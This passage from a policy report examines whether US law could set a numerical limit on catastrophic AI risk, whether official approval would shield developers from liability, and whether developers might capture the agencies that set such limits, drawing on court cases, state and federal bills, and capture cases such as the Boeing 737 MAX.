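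The June directive to Anthropic rested on export control law. Bullock called these powers "potentially legally questionable", noted that Congress had not designed them for frontier AI, and said the decision created a licensing regime in practice. A customer who asks a model questions does not obviously receive the technology behind it.

The government would also have had respectable arguments. Export rules have long covered sharing controlled technology with foreigners inside the United States, and judges are reluctant to second-guess national security decisions. Congress has also exempted export control decisions from the usual court review of an agency's reasoning. Anthropic would therefore have had to show that the government lacked the power altogether or had violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that the evidence was weak.

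Even if the directive was lawful, export law could not authorize a general risk tolerance. It governs what reaches foreigners, but a limit on the chance of a catastrophe must also cover American users. A nationwide limit would need a new statute, and if that statute plainly granted the power, the major questions doctrine would be little obstacle.

### Explaining the choice

Even an agency with clear authority must explain its decision. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court reviewed the Reagan administration's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The regulator had concluded that drivers would detach the automatic belts, but it had not considered requiring airbags alone. The Court found the decision arbitrary. An agency has to look at the relevant evidence, address the obvious alternatives and explain how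 the facts support its choice.

An agency that adopted Britain's one-in-5,000 figure would need to explain why a limit based on the danger to the neighbours of a few industrial sites suits software used all over the world, and why it should apply to each developer and not to the whole industry. It would also need to say whether a developer complies if its median risk estimate is under the limit, or whether its mean must be under as well. These questions can be answered, but a court could send the rule back if the agency ignored them. A later administration that wanted to loosen the limit would have to give reasons too.

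Courts defer more to agencies on scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the NRC's instruction that licensing boards assume permanently buried waste would release no radiation. The Court reasoned that judges should be most deferential when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", and that the NRC had acknowledged the uncertainty and been cautious in other parts of its calculation.

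That decision would protect much of an AI agency's work, such as estimating how many people will attempt a biological attack or how often a safeguard will fail. It gives less protection to the agency's choice of an acceptable risk level, because expertise can help to show that A's risk is 1% a year, but no scientific finding establishes that 1% is too high. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit was willing to defer to EPA's policy on which risks are acceptable, and quoted an earlier ruling that the agency, not the court, has the expertise to set that policy. After *Loper Bright*, an agency would be safer pointing to words in its statute that gave it the choice.

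The agency would also be wise to state its risk estimate and its tolerance separately in the rule. If it mixed a pessimistic estimate with a strict tolerance, a judge who doubted one might throw out both. The July bill would require the Under Secretary to publish every proposed regulation and invite comments, so developers and their critics could challenge each part before a court reviewed it.

### Penalties, dismissals and speech

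Some constitutional disputes concern how an agency enforces a limit and who runs the agency. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud in its own tribunal, because the accused had a right to a jury. A developer accused of lying about its risk estimates could make the same argument. The July bill avoids the problem by having the Attorney General or a state attorney general sue in court. A jury might then have to choose between two experts' estimates of a one-in-10,000 risk.

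Supporters of a public limit might want an independent commission to set it, so that a president who wanted to win a race with China could not dismiss the people responsible. That would add legal risk, because Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in a separate opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's FCC case that delegating power to independent agencies raises "substantial questions" under the Constitution. The FRONTIER Act gives the job to an Under Secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. This arrangement is safer in court, but an Under Secretary would be more likely than a commission to loosen the limit when the White House asked.

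A requirement to get a licence before releasing a model might also face a free-speech challenge. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein fought export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A panel of the federal appeals court in California ruled in Bernstein's favour in 1999, treating the licensing requirement as a prior restraint (a requirement to get official permission before speaking). The court withdrew the ruling to hear the case again, and the government relaxed the rules. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights or answers count as speech. A limit on the probability of mass death would be easier to defend than a limit on the subjects a model may discuss. Any licensing law would be easier to defend in court if it set short deadlines for the agency's decisions and allowed a quick appeal to a judge, as the Supreme Court required of film censors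 in 1965.

### Which wording would survive best?

Congress could write the limit as a number, as a comparison of benefits and risks, or as a ban on unreasonable risk.

| Text of the law | Main strength in court | Main weakness in court |
|---|---|---|
| No more than one chance in 10,000 a year of an incident that kills more than 50 people | Nobody can ask the agency to justify the level | The agency or the developer must still prove the estimate |
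| Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Gives the agency a clear principle | The agency must defend its figures for benefits as well as for risk |
| No unreasonable risk | Gives the agency wide discretion | Judges may add conditions, and each decision needs a fresh defence |

The number would be most likely to hold up in court if Congress set it by statute. Congress does not have to explain its decisions as an agency does, and a court would ask only whether the law had some rational basis, which a limit on the risk of mass death clearly has. The disputes over delegation, interpretation and major questions would mostly disappear, leaving the agency's estimate of a developer's risk, where judges defer most. Developer A's 1% is 100 times the limit in the table, so the agency's estimate could be 50 times too high and A would still be in breach. A developer whose estimate was close to the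 limit would have a much better chance of winning, particularly if the government had the burden of proof.

The benefit test would probably survive a constitutional challenge, but the agency would probably lose individual cases under it. If a life is valued at $13 million, an official who wanted to stop a model worth $200 billion a year would have to show that it caused more than 15,000 expected deaths a year. The official could argue that large disasters deserve extra weight, but a judge would decide whether the word "outweigh" allows it.

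"Unreasonable risk" has a discouraging history as a legal standard. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 used this standard, and EPA spent about ten years preparing an asbestos ban under it. In 1991 a federal appeals court threw out most of the ban, largely because EPA had not shown that a less burdensome rule would be inadequate. In 2016 Congress amended the Act to make EPA decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. With that change the standard is workable, and it would let an agency set a tolerance that Congress was unwilling to specify. But the agency would have to defend the tolerance under *State Farm*, and a new administration could reopen it.

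A number written into law is hard to correct. Congress could let the agency tighten the figure when new evidence justified it, but require a new law to loosen it. The statute would also have to say that the figure is a ceiling, which the Clean Air Act's one-in-a-million figure turned out not to be.

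## Would official approval protect a developer from liability?

Approval would usually help a developer in court but would not protect it completely. In the United States, a company can obey every safety rule and still lose an injury suit unless a law protects it. Such laws cover some medical devices, and Congress limits what the nuclear industry pays after an accident. Several AI proposals would give similar protection to frontier developers that accept audits or publish safety documents.

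### The ordinary rule

Suppose an agency approves a developer's plan to run a yearly risk of one in 10,000 that its model enables a biological attack, and such an attack happens. Victims would sue, mostly in state courts. They might allege negligence (a failure to take reasonable care) or argue that the model was a defective product. The jury could treat the agency's approval as evidence of care but still decide that a reasonable company would have done more.

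Most states follow this rule, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out in its summaries of the common law. Breaking a safety regulation has a much stronger effect than complying with one, because it makes a product defective with respect to the risk the regulation covers. Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* describes a bill that would treat AI similarly, so that a product that broke a safety regulation would automatically count as having inadequate warnings. An official limit might therefore help the victims of a developer that exceeded it more than it helps a developer that complied.

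A company can meet government safety standards and still be held liable. In 1978 a California jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages to a boy who was severely burned when another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind. The Pinto met the federal standards of its day, but jurors heard that Ford had known of cheap fixes. The judge cut the punitive damages to $3.5 million. An AI developer might fare no better if it had written down a 1% yearly chance of 60 deaths and the price of the safeguards it declined. Approval would at least let it argue that officials had seen the same figures and accepted them.

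Following industry custom isn't a full defence either. In 1932 a federal appeals court held a tugboat company liable for barges lost in a storm because its tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, even though few tug companies supplied them. If a government ratified the risk level that AI developers already use, a developer could cite both the custom and the endorsement, but a jury could still find the whole industry careless.

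Some states give compliance more weight. Texas presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met a mandatory federal standard for the risk in question. A plaintiff can overcome the presumption by showing that the standard was inadequate or that the manufacturer withheld information from the government.

### When federal approval blocks a suit

Congress's 1976 law on medical devices bars states from imposing requirements that differ from the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued after a balloon catheter burst in his coronary artery. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had given the catheter full premarket approval, which takes staff about 1,200 hours of review per application, and the maker could not change the design without permission. The Supreme Court held that a verdict requiring a safer design would be a state requirement, so the law barred the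 suit. Patients can still sue a company that broke the federal requirements.

Most devices reach the market by a quicker route, in which FDA staff mainly check whether a device is substantially equivalent to an older one. That review took about 20 hours. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a woman sue over a failed pacemaker cleared this way, partly because the agency had compared the pacemaker with older models and not judged whether it was safe.

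Whether approval protects a company from liability depends on more than the depth of the review. The FDA examines new drugs closely, yet in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) the Supreme Court upheld a verdict for a musician who lost an arm after an injection of an approved drug. Congress had not passed a clause overriding state-law claims over prescription drugs, and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning label without waiting for FDA approval. The Court also noted that the agency had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs and that lawsuits uncover unknown dangers.

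Nuclear licensing did not block suits either. Karen Silkwood, a laboratory analyst at an Oklahoma plutonium plant, was contaminated by plutonium from the plant in 1974. In *Silkwood v. Kerr-McGee* (1984), the Supreme Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not rule out the $10 million in punitive damages a jury had awarded her estate. Congress amended the law on nuclear accidents in 1988, and several appeals courts have since held that federal radiation limits define an operator's duty of care. Under those rulings, a neighbour whose dose was below the limit generally loses. They are the closest American precedent for treating compliance with a numerical limit as a full defence.

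A regulator's reasons for a rule can also affect liability. In 2000 the Supreme Court barred a claim that a 1987 Honda should have had an airbag, because the Transportation Department had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of restraint. An AI agency might similarly block claims if it announced that it had set the limit at one in 10,000 because a stricter one would deprive the public of too many benefits. If it called the figure a minimum standard, victims would have a much better argument that the developer should have done more.

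A frontier model resembles a drug more than a device in this respect. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, notes that developers update their models' weights almost weekly, so a regulator could hardly require permission for every change. A developer that could have added a filter at any time would find it hard to argue that official approval had prevented it from doing so.

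The July version of the FRONTIER Act would give developers an even weaker defence, because private assessors would judge their safeguards but could not stop a release. A favourable report would be useful evidence for the developer, but an unfavourable one could ruin its defence. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the assessors would have broad immunity, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. If an assessor was merely careless, victims would probably have to recover all their damages from the developer.

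Congress could also block injury suits by accident. In *Riegel*, the Court read the word "requirements" to include the duties that juries enforce under the common law, unless Congress indicates otherwise. A clause forbidding states to impose "any requirement" on frontier models could therefore end lawsuits its drafters never discussed. The June federal draft avoided this by expressly keeping victims' ordinary rights to sue. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would combine a federal duty of care with an override of state AI laws. Under a law like that, victims would need either a clause like the June draft's or a right to sue for breach of the federal duty.

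### Military contractors, terrorism and nuclear accidents

Companies that build equipment for the armed forces have a separate defence. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the family of a Marine helicopter pilot sued because the pilot had drowned behind an escape hatch that opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for a design defect if:

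- the government approved reasonably precise specifications
- the equipment met them
- the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

A developer that built a model to detailed military specifications might qualify for the government contractor defence. One that sold the Pentagon the same model as everyone else probably would not, and neither would one that only had a licence to sell to the public, because the government would not be buying equipment. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that such protections can shield AI companies even from liability for risks they should have anticipated. It proposes that defence suppliers face civil liability if they knowingly conceal serious risks, recklessly disregard warning signs or misrepresent their systems.

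The SAFETY Act of 2002 protects sellers of anti-terrorism technology. If the Department of Homeland Security designates a product, the Act caps the seller's liability for an act of terrorism at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and victims cannot win punitive damages. If the department also certifies the product, courts presume that the government contractor defence applies, and victims can overcome that presumption only by showing that the seller committed fraud or wilful misconduct when submitting information to the department. MGM Resorts invoked the Act after the 2017 mass shooting in Las Vegas, because its security contractor had a certification, but it settled with the victims for up to $800 million before a court ruled on the argument. A filter that detects requests for help with pathogens could plausibly count as anti-terrorism technology, but a general-purpose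 model would not fit that category as easily.

Congress capped the liability of nuclear reactor operators in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it renewed in 2024 for another 40 years. Operators carry private insurance and must pay into a shared fund after a serious accident. Together these provide about $16 billion, and the operators owe nothing beyond that. In return, operators must give up most of their defences after a major accident, so victims don't have to prove negligence. The Act also commits Congress to consider further compensation if the money runs out, but it does not guarantee any amount.

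| Product | What officials examine | Can victims sue over the approved design or warning? |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk medical devices | Safety and effectiveness, about 1,200 hours | Mostly no |
| Devices cleared by the quicker route | Equivalence to an older device, about 20 hours | Yes |
| Brand-name drugs | Safety and effectiveness | Usually yes |
| Nuclear plants | Design and operation | Yes, within dose limits and a cap |
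| Military equipment | Reasonably precise specifications | No, if the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew of |

### What protection does to a $5 million safeguard

Suppose the biological attack in the earlier example would do $100 billion of harm, and the government has approved a yearly chance of one in 10,000. The developer could buy a safeguard for $5 million a year that cuts the chance to one in 100,000. This would reduce the expected harm from $10 million a year to $1 million, a saving of $9 million, so the safeguard is worth buying. Whether the developer buys it depends on how much of the $100 billion it expects to pay.

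| Legal rule | Average payment if the attack happens | Yearly saving from the safeguard | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer always pays in full | $100 billion | $9 million | Yes |
| Victims win 80% of the time | $80 billion | $7.2 million | Yes |
| Victims win 40% of the time because juries respect the approval | $40 billion | $3.6 million | No |
| The law caps liability at $16 billion | $16 billion | $1.4 million | No |
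| The law protects a developer that stays within the approved level | Nothing | Nothing | No |

The developer breaks even on the safeguard if it expects to pay about $56 billion. The third row shows that approval could remove the incentive to buy it without formal immunity, by making juries more lenient. Buying the safeguard would also impress a jury, but that would raise the saving in that row to at most $4 million. Because a company cannot pay more than it has, a developer worth $50 billion would save at most $4.5 million and would not buy the safeguard under any of these rules.

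If the regulator had set the limit at one in 100,000, the developer would have had to buy the safeguard anyway, so a liability shield does little damage when the approved level is right. But the regulator would have to find every worthwhile safeguard itself. If the developer's engineers later thought of a $500,000 measure that would cut the risk to one in a million, it would save $900,000 a year in expected harm, but the developer would have no financial reason to adopt or disclose it. Companies' influence over the approved level makes this problem worse.

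### Bills that trade oversight for protection

Ball makes the most developed proposal for trading certification for liability protection. A government commission would license private bodies to certify developers that opt in and undergo yearly audits. Certified developers would be protected from all tort liability (civil liability for wrongful injury) when a user misuses their model. The protection would not cover harm to people from a model that escaped during internal testing, or claims under consumer protection and civil rights statutes. It would lapse if the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

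Going without the $5 million safeguard would probably be ordinary carelessness, not gross negligence, so Ball's full shield would still protect the developer, which would save the money. Ball also suggests weaker versions, in which the full shield could apply only to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that size, the shield could disappear or become a presumption of reasonable care, which victims could rebut. Without the shield, the developer would face the full $100 billion and buy the safeguard.

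The Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected developers from liability only for the largest disasters. Under the bill, a developer is not liable for "critical harms" that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it published a safety protocol and a transparency report and followed the protocol before release. A critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Families could therefore sue a developer whose carelessness helped someone kill 99 people with a nerve agent, but if 100 people died, a developer that had met the bill's conditions would be protected.

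The conditions were also easy to meet. A developer with a similar protocol of its own would count as compliant if it agreed to follow the EU's code of practice or to let a federal agency test its models. It would not have to do well in the tests or fix any problems the agency found. Several of the largest developers had already signed the EU code, so the bill would have given them protection for something they were doing anyway.

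OpenAI backed the bill, according to Tolomia's *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* (2026), but it stalled in May when the state senate sent it back to a procedural committee. Illinois enacted SB 315 instead. Victims have no right to sue under SB 315, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. This does not make developers immune, because victims could still bring ordinary negligence claims. The framework that SB 315 requires developers to publish from 2028 could serve as evidence in those claims.

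California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, resembles Ball's plan. The attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. In an early version, certification would have given a developer a defence against claims for personal injury and property damage.

The federal RISE Act, from Senator Cynthia Lummis, would offer developers liability protection in exchange for transparency alone. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025) calls it the first stand-alone bill to pair a conditional liability shield with a duty to disclose how developers train and specify their models. The bill mainly concerns AI tools' mistakes when used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, so it would have little bearing on a biological attack. A developer could also publish everything about a model without reducing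 its risk.

### Proposals that keep or extend liability

The SAFE AI Act would add government standards while still allowing lawsuits. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, promises civil penalties, and the December draft adds liability for some harm to third parties. The penalties give a developer a reason to meet the standards, and the liability gives it a reason to reduce risk further. In the safeguard example, a developer at the approved risk of one in 10,000 would still save money by buying the safeguard if the draft's liability covered most of the $100 billion.

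Other lawmakers want to widen liability after the summer's AI break-ins. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*).

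Advocates of strict liability would make approval almost irrelevant in court. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) compares frontier AI with activities that common law treats as abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with explosives. Under the bill, a developer would pay for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, defect, or compliance with industry practice". Victims could bring class actions, and the developer could not force them into private arbitration. The first row of the table would then apply, at least up to the limit of what the developer could pay.

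Courts could make it easier for victims to sue developers, even without new legislation. Ramakrishnan argues in the *Yale Journal on Regulation* that when a model behaves much as a criminal would, a judge should let the case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still present its approval to the jury, but could no longer get the case dismissed merely because the victim had not identified a specific failure.

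### The EU's new directive

The EU's revised product liability directive applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and victims do not have to prove carelessness. If a product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the harm that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective.

Compliance is only a factor for the court to weigh, unless the legal requirement itself caused the defect, in which case the manufacturer is not liable. This could happen if a law required a design that turned out to be dangerous. A maximum risk of one in 10,000 would not normally fall under this exception, because a developer could meet that limit and still choose to make its system safer. Signing the EU's code of practice would not give a developer immunity from these claims either.

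A forum post, *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, argues that most claimants will not be able to prove that an AI system caused their harm. The directive eases this problem by letting courts presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. It also drops the old directive's option for countries to cap total liability for deaths and injuries. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain harms such as injury and damage to private property. The directive would not cover a large share of the $100 billion, such as the income businesses lose during an epidemic.

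### Why give protection at all?

A jury sees the person a product injured but not the people it helped. Justice Antonin Scalia made this point in *Riegel*. He noted that the FDA had approved a heart device for children, even though fewer than half of those who used it survived, because the alternative was worse. An AI agency could likewise weigh the risk of an attack against the medical discoveries a model makes possible. If it has done that openly and competently, a jury that demands a stricter risk level overrules a public decision with less information than the agency had.

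Ball adds that juries with no expertise in AI would write the first real safety standards, in whatever order accidents reached court. Frivolous or badly reasoned cases could delay American developers for months. Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By Ball's figures, victims receive roughly half of what defendants pay in tort cases, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme for vaccine injuries. Ball also points out that phone and electricity companies are not liable when customers use their services to commit crimes.

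The phone comparison works for fraud, since a criminal who lost access to one model could probably write the emails anyway. It works less well for a biological attack, where the model might supply the skill that the attacker lacks. Phone and electricity companies are also among the most heavily regulated in America, as Ball acknowledges, so their protection from liability came with far more government control than a yearly private audit would impose.

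A better argument for protection is that it could persuade developers to accept oversight that they can now refuse. For example, a legal shield would give a company a reason to stay in CAISI's voluntary testing. This argument would no longer hold if Congress made oversight compulsory, because the government would be offering protection in return for something it could require. Developers would still want predictable liability, but that would be a reason to limit the shield to what is needed to make liability predictable.

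### Making the shield lapse

A law that shields developers from liability can withdraw that protection from those who conceal risks. The *Boyle* defence, the SAFETY Act, the Texas presumption and Ball's plan all contain such a condition. But victims also need a way to enforce it. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients accused a consultant of lying to the FDA to get bone screws cleared, and the Supreme Court held that they could not sue over the alleged fraud because policing it was the agency's job. Appeals courts have since disagreed about whether a victim can use concealment to defeat a state-law presumption when the FDA has not found fraud. An AI statute would have to say expressly that victims may prove concealment and obtain the developer's internal documents to do so.

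Even if developers lost their protection for concealing information, a developer could disclose everything and still decline to buy the $5 million safeguard. Congress could require each protected developer to report the safeguards it had considered and rejected, with the cost and estimated effect on risk of each. The regulator could then tighten the limit or order the developer to buy the safeguard, and a developer that omitted a rejected safeguard from its report would lose its protection. Ball's commission could also revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would strip protection from every developer the certifier had approved. This would give developers a reason to avoid lax certifiers, but a careful developer would also lose protection because of someone else's failure.

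If a legal shield blocks victims' claims against a developer, they usually cannot recover damages from the government instead. After a fire on a Boeing 707 killed more than 120 people near Paris in 1973, the airline and victims' families sued the US government over its certification of the aircraft. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that the government's immunity for policy choices covered officials' decisions about how to check aircraft. That immunity would almost certainly also cover the choice of an acceptable level of AI risk.

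The vaccine programme shows one way to fill the gap. Manufacturers have substantial protection from suits, and a small tax on each dose pays for a fund that compensates injured people without proof of fault. Frontier developers could pay into a similar fund, with contributions that rose with their estimated risk. If the fund charged the developer in the example for its full expected harm each year, buying the safeguard would cut the annual charge from $10 million to $1 million, so the developer would buy it. That would restore the incentive that the shield removed, but only if the fund's managers could tell a one-in-10,000 risk from a one-in-100,000 risk.

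## Would developers end up writing the limits they must meet?

Developers could end up writing a good part of their own limits, because an agency that set limits for frontier AI would have to learn about the models from the companies that build them. Regulators in other industries have come to favor the firms they oversee, although the evidence is more mixed than critics of regulation suggest. Whether this happened has depended a lot on who chose and paid the people checking the firms.

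### What counts as capture

The usual name for this is *regulatory capture*. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes a broad definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. By that definition, even a helpful comment from a developer would be capture if it changed the limit. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), use a narrower definition, in which industry influence must also produce a policy that goes against the public interest. Under theirs, it would not be capture if a developer persuaded an agency to adopt a limit of one in 10,000 and that limit was sensible.

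Regulatory capture can happen without bribery. An agency without its own estimate of what safeguards can achieve will tend to regard the industry's usual level as realistic and anything stricter as impractical. Private assessors may want to keep the developers who hire them as clients. Officials may have worked for a developer or hope to work for one later.

Large companies can also benefit from expensive rules. A compliance bill of $20 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, and 20% for one that earns $100 million. This advantage is probably the least serious problem at the frontier. Only three of the 17 experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed discussed AI companies using policy against competitors, and one said that regulatory barriers hardly matter next to "billion-dollar training runs". Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator partly for fear of capture,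 says large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers. Ball also expects pressure from groups that AI threatens, such as lawyers and media companies, and those groups might want limits that are too strict.

### Why ratification is especially exposed

An agency that ratifies industry levels starts from the companies' own figures. Suppose five developers publish the yearly chance they accept of an attack that kills at least 50 people, and their figures are one in 100, one in 1,000, one in 2,000, one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. If the agency adopts the middle figure, the official limit is one in 2,000, which is two and a half times as lax as Britain's limit for a major industrial site. The strictest developer would then have official permission to run 50 times the risk it accepts now.

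The companies could also move the limit without changing any safeguards. If B published one in 1,000 instead, that would become the middle figure and double the permitted risk. Using the average instead of the middle figure would be worse, because A's figure would account for about 86% of it.

No developer publishes figures like these, so for now a government would mostly be ratifying capability thresholds. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want this, since a law codifying their practices would cost them little and force competitors to match them. The July FRONTIER Act leaves some room for it. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, developers must build "widely-accepted" industry approaches into their frameworks, and the Under Secretary must take existing best practices into account when writing minimum requirements for assessments. If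 the only established practices are the developers' own, developers will be judged against those practices.

However, regulators that depend on industry data do not always adopt the limit industry prefers. The US nuclear regulator chose safety goals ten times stricter than many companies wanted because it started from the risks of everyday life, not from what plant operators said they could accept. An AI agency could likewise derive a limit from outside sources before asking developers for theirs.

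### Boeing's employees and the FAA

The best-documented recent case is in aviation, where the FAA lets selected Boeing employees act on its behalf when they check that aircraft meet its rules. In 2018 and 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down.

The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, blamed Boeing's errors and the FAA's "regulatory capture". In 2013, one of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA agreed with a plan to avoid presenting MCAS as a new function, because a new function would bring closer scrutiny and more pilot training. Four of these employees knew that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, but the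 committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four seconds. In a 2016 Boeing survey of these representatives, 39% of those who replied perceived "undue pressure". FAA managers also sided with Boeing against their own experts on several design questions.

The criticism came from both parties. The Senate Commerce Committee, then chaired by a Republican, found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots while the agency was deciding whether the plane could fly again.

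The FAA's limit on catastrophic system failures remained strict, but Boeing did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have attracted more scrutiny. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An AI developer that decided which of its models' abilities counted as dangerous could likewise meet a strict limit on paper.

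The FAA has since found a better way to delegate. In 2019 it took back from Boeing the job of issuing the final certificate for each finished 737 MAX. In August 2023 its oversight officials asked their superiors to let Boeing resume the job, according to an inspector general's report cited by the Senate Commerce Committee. Five months later a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing issued certificates for some aircraft in alternating weeks. The FAA returned the job to Boeing in July 2026, after eight months in which findings were comparable in both sets of weeks (FAA, 2026).

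That is fairly good evidence that an agency can delegate safely if it keeps doing the work itself for comparison. But a final sign-off confirms that a finished aircraft is safe to operate and does not reassess whether its design is safe. Boeing also knew that the FAA was comparing the results.

### Who pays the assessor?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, companies that sold bonds chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Banking rules let banks hold less capital against highly rated securities, so these private opinions affected a legal requirement. The commission Congress set up to investigate the crisis reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Bad assumptions about house prices explain part of that failure, so it does not prove that the fees corrupted the ratings.

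Cleaner evidence comes from the 1970s. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, while its rival S&P charged investors until 1974. The accounting researchers John Jiang, Mary Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds and found that S&P's were lower than Moody's while S&P charged investors, but rose to match them once it charged issuers.

The July bill would also have each very large developer hire its own assessor, an IVO. King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that competition would reward IVOs for good work, because no developer wants one that is known to be slow or incompetent, or that charges more. But a thorough IVO may well be slower and more expensive than a careless one. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found that as a third credit rating agency, Fitch, gained market share, its rivals' ratings rose and became worse at predicting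 default.

An IVO would also have few possible customers, since only a handful of developers meet the bill's size test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which proposes private audits under public supervision, warns about this kind of dependence, citing the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard, where auditors relied on a few large clients for most of their revenue.

Suppose an IVO expects $20 million in profit from each of three developers over the next few years. If a failing report raises the chance of losing that client by 30 percentage points, an honest failing report costs the IVO $6 million on average. A lenient report could lose the IVO its licence, and with it the full $60 million, but if officials would catch only 5% of lenient reports, the expected loss is $3 million. Leniency would be more profitable than honesty unless officials caught it at least 10% of the time.

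Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors routinely reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people recheck some of their readings. Those auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution. The researchers changed several things at once, so it is hard to know which mattered most, but an AI agency could copy all of them.

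### Fees and job offers

Since 1992, drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration a fee when they apply for approval, now more than $4 million for a full application, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines. Fees cover about two-thirds of the cost of its drug programme. Congress renews the arrangement every five years, after the agency negotiates the terms with the industry.

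A company pays the FDA's fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, so the fee does not reward approval the way an issuer's business rewards a generous credit rating. The review deadlines that come with the fees are more worrying. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline had more safety problems later, although the FDA disputed their data. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval under the fee system had saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that patients had lost at most 56,000 to unsafe drugs, which would be a net gain. An AI agency could use fees to hire enough staff, but it should not let developers negotiate the risk limit along with the deadlines.

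The evidence on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials more lenient is also mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. By contrast, a study of lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission found that those who later joined law firms defending companies against the agency had generally been tougher enforcers, perhaps because toughness demonstrated their skill. An AI developer would probably value an official who understood a complicated rule, but it might avoid hiring one known for rejecting models.

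### Is AI policy already captured?

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in January and February 2024 did not think developers would end up writing their own limits, though many worried about the industry's influence. They feared weak rules, or none, more than rules designed to keep out competitors. In 15 of the 17 interviews, experts identified agenda-setting as a channel of influence, and one said that voluntary policies such as Anthropic's effectively set the agenda for regulation. The researchers did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and the United States then had no rules in force for general-purpose AI.

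Later researchers are more alarmed but do not settle the question. Birhane, Angius and colleagues, in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026), listed 27 ways in which companies can influence regulation and counted 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about lobbying, where many would be expected. They call the problem an emergency but say their study does not measure how much capture occurs.

Birhane and colleagues' most relevant example is the EU's Code of Practice, which industry helped draft. They say each stage weakened the text until protections for human rights became optional. They also point to a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote industry-friendly policies, with backing from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Developers now write legislation too. Anthropic, for example, drafted a bill and circulated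 it in Congress.

People move between government and the AI industry in both directions. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government institute that became CAISI, joined Anthropic in 2025. The same year, Michael Kratsios, formerly an executive at the AI data company Scale AI, became President Trump's science adviser. Neither move shows that anyone changed a decision, and the government can hardly recruit AI experts without hiring from the industry.

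### Which safeguards would help?

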